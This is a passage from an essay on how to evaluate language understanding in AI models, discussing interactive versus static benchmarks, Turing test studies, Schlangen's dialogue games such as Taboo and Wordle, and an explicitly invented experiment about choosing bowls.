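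An interactionist can object that both studies treat conversation as a poor way to deliver a complete message. On this view, someone with a headache doesn't start with a complete description, but learns what to mention when the other party asks, for example, whether her neck is stiff. She comes to understand what her symptoms mean and what to do about them through the exchange, and showing that a model can answer complete descriptions doesn't show that it can take part in that process.

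This is a fair description of many consultations and a good reason to test models in them. But neither experiment could support the constitutive claim, because the doctors and the makers of the maths problems had decided on the right answers before any conversation began. In the medical study, people who talked with a model also gave worse answers than people who didn't. The conversation harmed their understanding of their situation, which makes it a contextual factor.

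Further experiments could help show where the failure comes from, and Li and colleagues have already tried one. They replayed conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged". This raised scores by less than three points on average, although changing a single reply sometimes turned a failure into a success. If the model's replies were the main problem, removing them should have helped much more. The test is imperfect because the user's messages stayed the same, and some had been worded as answers to the missing replies. But it suggests that much of the difficulty comes from receiving the information in separate messages, whether or not anyone really responds in between.

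For the medical study, researchers could separately measure how completely each person describes symptoms, how well each model handles incomplete descriptions, and how well each person chooses from a list of suggestions. If these measurements predicted which pairs of person and model would succeed, individualism would explain the results well. If they didn't, the interactionist could reasonably claim that the explanation left out something about the exchange.

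Even that would not establish the constitutive claim. As with the overhearers of the tangram conversations, researchers would also have to compare the patients with people who read the same conversations just as attentively and reached the same correct answers. They could then add a new symptom and see whether the patients handled it better than the readers did.

### What a benchmark score is still good for

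A person can get full marks on a written driving test and still drive dangerously, because the test measures something narrower than driving. This doesn't mean that the ability to drive belongs partly to the other cars. An individualist can likewise say that static benchmarks measure something narrower than understanding, and should take the two studies as seriously as an interactionist does.

Bean and colleagues also gave the three models 236 questions from a standard medical examination, chosen to match the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually passed. Yet in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20 per cent of the people using it in that scenario gave a correct answer. The examination was valid evidence of the models' medical knowledge, but a poor guide to whether they would help a patient.

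These studies also cast doubt on whether benchmarks are useful for choosing between models. Of the three models, Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions without a user and Command R+ was the worst, but Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation. The differences in conversation were within the margin of error, so they don't show that Command R+ was the best, but its lower score in the test without a user did not predict a worse result with people.

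A static score is also valid evidence only for claims about understanding in the conditions tested. GPT-4.1 scored 93 per cent on database queries, which shows that it can usually interpret a complete request. It scored 46 per cent when the same requests came from someone who was still explaining them, so the higher score can't be taken as evidence that it understands requests in that setting.

Scores from conversations have the opposite weakness, since they don't show what caused a failure. If we knew only that fewer than 35 per cent of people using GPT-4o named a relevant condition, we couldn't tell whether the model lacked medical knowledge, the person left out the stiff neck, or the model gave the right answer and the person ignored it. Bean and colleagues could separate these possibilities because they also tested the models alone and kept the conversations. Laban and colleagues could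 rule out rewording as the cause because they also sent all the pieces in one message. A test in conversation therefore needs a matching test without conversation, whichever view of understanding is right.

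## Tests of understanding that use dialogue

The Turing test is the oldest well-known proposal for testing a machine in conversation. The British mathematician Alan Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to discuss, so in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room, and has to say which is the person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, machines would play so well that an average interrogator would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes.

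### Passing for a person

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game with 284 people, who were either students or paid volunteers from the internet. The interrogator chatted with both witnesses at once on a split screen for up to five minutes. Some models received little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, with some background about the game and recent news. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-following program from the 1960s.

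| Witness | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without the persona | 21% |

Interrogators who couldn't tell a machine from a person would judge the machine to be the human half the time. The interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona much more often, so it seemed more human to them than the real human did. Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama met Turing's forecast, because interrogators identified them correctly less than 70 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with another 205 people and 15-minute games. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time, Llama 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent, so the models' success wasn't just due to the short time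 limit in the first experiment.

These results show that models can pass for people in a short chat, but they are poor evidence about understanding. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without making it better at working out what people mean. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, but a good test of understanding would distinguish them, because GPT-4o can summarise a document while ELIZA mostly turns people's remarks back into questions.

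Most interrogators weren't trying to test understanding. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Many based their verdicts on style, such as a typing mistake. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Interrogators who judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something were right more often than most. A model that explained a passage of *Middlemarch* very well might therefore fail because its explanation was too good. Turing saw a version of this problem in 1950. He pointed out that slow, inaccurate arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine, and that a machine might think very differently from a person.

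Jones and Bergen reply that tricks of style can't be the whole explanation, because the model has to seem more human than a real person who is also trying to seem human. Their reply isn't convincing, because they also say that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AI systems talk. A model could match that idea better than a real person does largely through its style. Jones and Bergen also suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had played the same character. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, extended the idea to six tasks, including captioning pictures and associating words, and ran 72,191 tests. These tasks still measure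 imitation, though testing them separately can show where the imitation is weakest.

Turing's paper also describes a better test of understanding. He notes that examiners already use a version of the game with only one witness, the oral examination, to find out whether a student "really understands something" or has learned it by rote. In his example, a machine has written a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. The machine doesn't have to pretend to be anyone in this test, and it couldn't get far with memorised replies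 because each question depends on the previous answer.

An individualist can support oral examinations, because an examiner can use questions to find out what a person understands without assuming that the questions are part of that understanding.

### Four kinds of language use

The students in the Turing test experiment mistook the models for humans less often than the online volunteers did. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on common ground with their fellow students, for instance by asking about lunch spots on campus.

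Shared context is one of two dimensions that Schlangen (2023), in *On General Language Understanding*, uses to classify uses of language. The other is interactivity, which is roughly how far the listener can influence what the speaker says. Combining the two gives four kinds of use:

| | Much shared context | Little shared context |
|---|---|---|
| More interactive | A parent talking with a small child | A passenger buying a ticket from a clerk |
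| Less interactive | A letter to an old friend | A technical manual |

Ana and Ben's conversation in the kitchen is the same kind of case as the parent and child. The writer of a manual, by contrast, has to prevent most misunderstandings in advance, because readers can't interrupt and may have little in common with the writer.

Schlangen argued in 2023 that all the large general benchmarks covered only language use with little interaction and little shared context. One of them, SuperGLUE, included puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. For example, if a ball crashes through a table "because it was made of styrofoam", a model has to work out that "it" is the table. By June 2023 the best model scored 91.3 on SuperGLUE, above the 89.8 its makers had calculated for people. Schlangen thought this showed that the benchmark had missed much of what understanding involves, not that machines had mastered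 understanding.

His claim no longer describes the field. Researchers have since tested models in reference games, with instructions given in pieces, and with people asking about symptoms. But these tests mostly pair a model with a stranger, so they cover uses with little shared context better than uses with a lot. A model might do well in all of them and still be poor at helping a family it has talked to every day for a year.

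Schlangen sets three requirements. First, models of general language understanding should cover conversation in a shared situation as well as detached writing. Second, researchers should state what they think understanding involves before they try to measure it. Third, people who use a model should be clear about what they take its responses to indicate and what justifies that interpretation.

Schlangen's own account of understanding includes knowledge of the language and the world, a representation of the situation under discussion, a record of what the speakers have said, and beliefs about the other person. It also includes processes such as conversational grounding and learning during a conversation. Ben would need most of these to fetch the right bowl. Schlangen describes understanding as both individual and social, but an individualist can accept this part of his account, because even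 the beliefs about Ana are in Ben's head.

The third requirement adds the social part. Schlangen distinguishes understanding as a symptom of an inner state from understanding as a signal that offers a commitment. Ben's reaching for the chipped bowl is a symptom. If he says, "Got it, the chipped one," he also commits himself, and Ana can complain if he brings the other bowl. A benchmark compares a response with the expected one, so it measures symptoms. In most real uses, people want more than symptoms. If a computer rejects someone's loan application, that person wants to know the reasons and who will take responsibility if they are bad.

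Schlangen doubts that a model could make commitments without human involvement. He suggests that language models may be able to model language understanding but not understand language. That conclusion follows only if making commitments is part of understanding, and the two-year-old who fetches the right bowl is a reason to doubt that it is. Commitments matter more for whether people should rely on a response. A hospital that uses a model can tell patients who is responsible for the model's advice, which a better benchmark score would not establish.

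### Taboo with a referee

Schlangen's group in Potsdam put his proposal into practice with a set of dialogue games. In *clembench*, Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues (2023) define a dialogue game as an activity with a clear beginning and end, in which players try to reach a set goal mainly by producing and understanding language. A program called the Game Master gives players the rules, passes on their messages, and ends the game if a player keeps breaking the rules on how to reply.

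In Taboo, one player describes a word so that the other can guess it, without using the word itself or any word on a list of related ones. If the word is "ugly", the list might be "displeasing", "despicable" and "unattractive". The guesser has three tries. A correct guess earns the pair 100 points on the first try, 50 on the second and 33 on the third, and the pair earns nothing if all three guesses are wrong. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of a game in which Llama 3.1 405B played both roles. The first clue for "ugly" described something unpleasing to the eye, and the first guess was "eyesore". This is a reasonable guess, and the describer then has to work out what was misleading about the clue.

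The researchers record how many games a model finishes within the rules, and how well it plays the ones it finishes. In the first results, Chalamalasetti and colleagues found that GPT-4, playing Taboo with a copy of itself, finished 95 per cent of its games and averaged 76 points in them. GPT-3 also averaged 76, but it finished only 29 per cent. In the lecture slides *Understanding Understanding*, Schlangen (2024) multiplies the two figures, which gives about 72 for GPT-4 and 22 for GPT-3. Anyone who saw only these combined scores might conclude that GPT-3 was bad at describing and guessing words, when its main problem was keeping to the rules. But the few games it finished may have been easy ones.

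Another of the games tests common ground more directly. A traveller answers a travel agent's questions, and the Game Master sometimes interrupts to ask the traveller privately whether the agent already knows something, such as the destination. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude answered the agent very well. Their main mistake on the private questions was to say that the agent didn't know things they had already told the agent. The private questions are useful because a conversation can go smoothly even when one party has lost track of what the other knows.

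Schlangen and colleagues report that people averaged 87 points on four of the original games, including 80.5 on Taboo. The best model on the 2025 leaderboard, o3-mini, averaged 82 on the same games. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the five-point gap does not measure how the best models of late 2026 compare with people. Schlangen and colleagues also cite Momentè and colleagues, who compared games with static benchmarks, found that games distinguished between models more finely, and recommended using both.

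In Taboo, two players are scored together. Quality multiplied by the share of games finished was about 62 when GPT-4 gave the clues and GPT-3.5 guessed, and about 44 when they swapped roles. There were too few games for the exact figures to be reliable, but they show that a model's result can depend on its role and its partner. In most clembench runs, a model plays with a copy of itself, which can make coordination easier, as the reference games showed. The newer version of the software also lets a person play with a model.

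### A board and a partner

clembench also includes Wordle, in which a player tries to guess a five-letter word and learns which letters were right. If the word is "apple" and the player guesses "alone", the *a* and the *e* are in the right places, the *l* belongs somewhere else, and the word has no *o* or *n*. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 followed the rules in every game of Wordle but averaged under 5 points out of 100, far below its average in Taboo.

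Both games are interactive evaluations, because what the player writes affects what comes next, but only Taboo requires communicative interaction. In Wordle, a fixed rule produces the feedback without interpreting the guess. For a given target word, "alone" gets the same feedback whoever guesses it and whatever came before it. In Taboo, the guesser has to interpret the clue, and the describer can learn something about that interpretation from a wrong guess.

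ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of interaction with an environment. It consists of small visual games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve all the games, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent in a run that ARC Prize verified, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3 per cent with the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent with the standard setup.

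These scores are good evidence that models can now learn unfamiliar rules from the results of their own actions. They don't show how well a model understands people, because the games include nobody who means something by what happens or who could have overlooked something, like the second blue bowl. Changing the setup changed the same model's score by 30 points, so the software around a model can also matter a lot in an interactive test.

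### Choosing a test to fit the role of interaction

If interaction is a contextual factor, researchers should give the model the same tasks with and without it and report both scores. Neither is the model's true score, because which one matters depends on how the model will be used. A company that wants the model to summarise documents overnight needs the score without interaction, while a shop that wants it to take customers' orders needs the score with interaction.

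If interaction is needed only for learning to understand, a static test of the finished capacity may be enough, just as an examiner can find out whether someone can swim without having watched her lessons. Such a test can't show whether the interaction was necessary. To find that out, researchers have to vary how models learn, as they did in the BabyLM challenge. If Davidson's argument is right, even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model had the kind of history that gives words their meaning.

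Interaction can also be an enabling condition at the time of the test. If a request fits two bowls equally well, a model that can't ask which one is meant has to guess, so a static test of such requests would measure luck. Researchers could let the model ask, or keep the test static and accept "Which one?" as the correct answer.

If some understanding consists partly of interaction, researchers have to assess that understanding in the pair, because a static test of one member would cover at most part of it. But counting the pair's successes isn't enough, because a pair can succeed without understanding, as it would if Ben held up each bowl in turn.

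A test of the interactionist's best case would also need different scoring. Suppose Ana has no particular bowl in mind until Ben asks. A researcher can't write the answer key in advance, because there is no right answer until Ana and Ben have talked. Afterward, the researcher could ask them separately which bowl they settled on and why a different one wouldn't do. If their answers matched, that would be good evidence that they had reached a common interpretation. But an individualist could fairly point out that the researcher learned this by questioning each person alone.

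### An invented experiment

Suppose researchers want to know how much a model gains from being able to ask questions. This experiment and its figures are invented. Ana has photographs of twelve bowls and chooses one before she starts writing. The model sees the same photographs in a different order and has to pick the bowl she chose. The researchers test it on 400 requests in each of three conditions.

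| What the model receives | Right bowl |
|---|---|
| Ana's first message | 70% |
| The full transcript of a conversation about the same bowl between Ana and Ben | 82% |
| Ana's first message, and the chance to ask her questions | 96% |

The researchers end each transcript before Ana confirms Ben's choice, since otherwise the model could read off the answer.

The 12-point difference between the first two conditions measures how much the rest of Ana and Ben's conversation helps a reader. The model doesn't interact with anyone in either condition. In the second, it is an overhearer, and it benefits when Ben happens to ask about something it also needed to know.

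The 14-point difference between the last two conditions is the advantage of having one's own conversation over reading someone else's. This advantage shouldn't all be attributed to taking part, because the model also got different information when it had its own conversation. It could ask about the two bowls it was choosing between, whereas Ben may have been choosing between two others.

To give both copies of the model the same information, the researchers could show a fresh copy the transcript of the first copy's conversation with Ana. If the fresh copy scored 95 per cent, the advantage would have come almost entirely from asking the right questions. If it scored 84, taking part would have contributed something besides information. The higher score is more likely, for the same reason that a newcomer given the full record of a reference game should do about as well as the player it replaced.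 The result is harder to predict for people, so the researchers should test them too.

They could also rewrite each of the model's conversations as a single message from Ana containing everything she had said. If the model scored 99 per cent from these messages, asking questions would still have helped it by getting information out of Ana, but receiving that information bit by bit would have lowered its score by 3 points. Comparing 70 with 96 would show only the combined effect.

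Ana should be the partner in every condition, because a more patient partner would improve only the conversations. She should also write her first message before she learns whether the model can reply. Rogers and colleagues found that people began with shorter messages when others could reply. If Ana wrote only "the blue one" because she expected a question, the score of 70 per cent would measure how well the model copes with an unfinished request. The researchers could add a condition in which she knows that the model can't reply and tries to write a complete description. If the model then scored 90 per cent, better writing would provide most of the apparent benefit of conversation.

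The number of requests matters too. With 100 separate requests in each condition, the margin of error on the difference between 70 and 82 per cent would be about 12 points, so chance could account for almost all of the difference. With 400 requests in each condition, the margin would be about 6 points.

The next step is to change the partner. Suppose the model's score falls from 96 per cent with Ana to 86 with Dan, who gives vague answers. A second model scores 88 with Ana. If Dan is simply a worse partner by 10 points, the second model should score about 78 with him. If it does, researchers can predict a pair's score from one figure for each model and one for each partner, and they need not credit the pair with anything its members lack. If the second model scores 92 with Dan instead, some partners must suit each other better than others. An interactionist might take this as support, but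 an individualist could reply that Dan and the second model each had the same habits of description before they met. Researchers could check this by measuring those habits beforehand.

The rise from 70 to 96 per cent shows how much asking questions helps the model, but the 96 per cent can't be divided into 70 points of the model's own understanding and 26 points of interaction. If someone can read 70 letters on an eye chart without her glasses and 96 with them, it doesn't follow that about a quarter of her seeing consists of glasses. An individualist can say that the model understood more requests because it had better information, while an interactionist can say that when it asked a question, its understanding consisted partly of the question and the answer. Both would predict the same 96 per cent and a lower score when the model can't ask.
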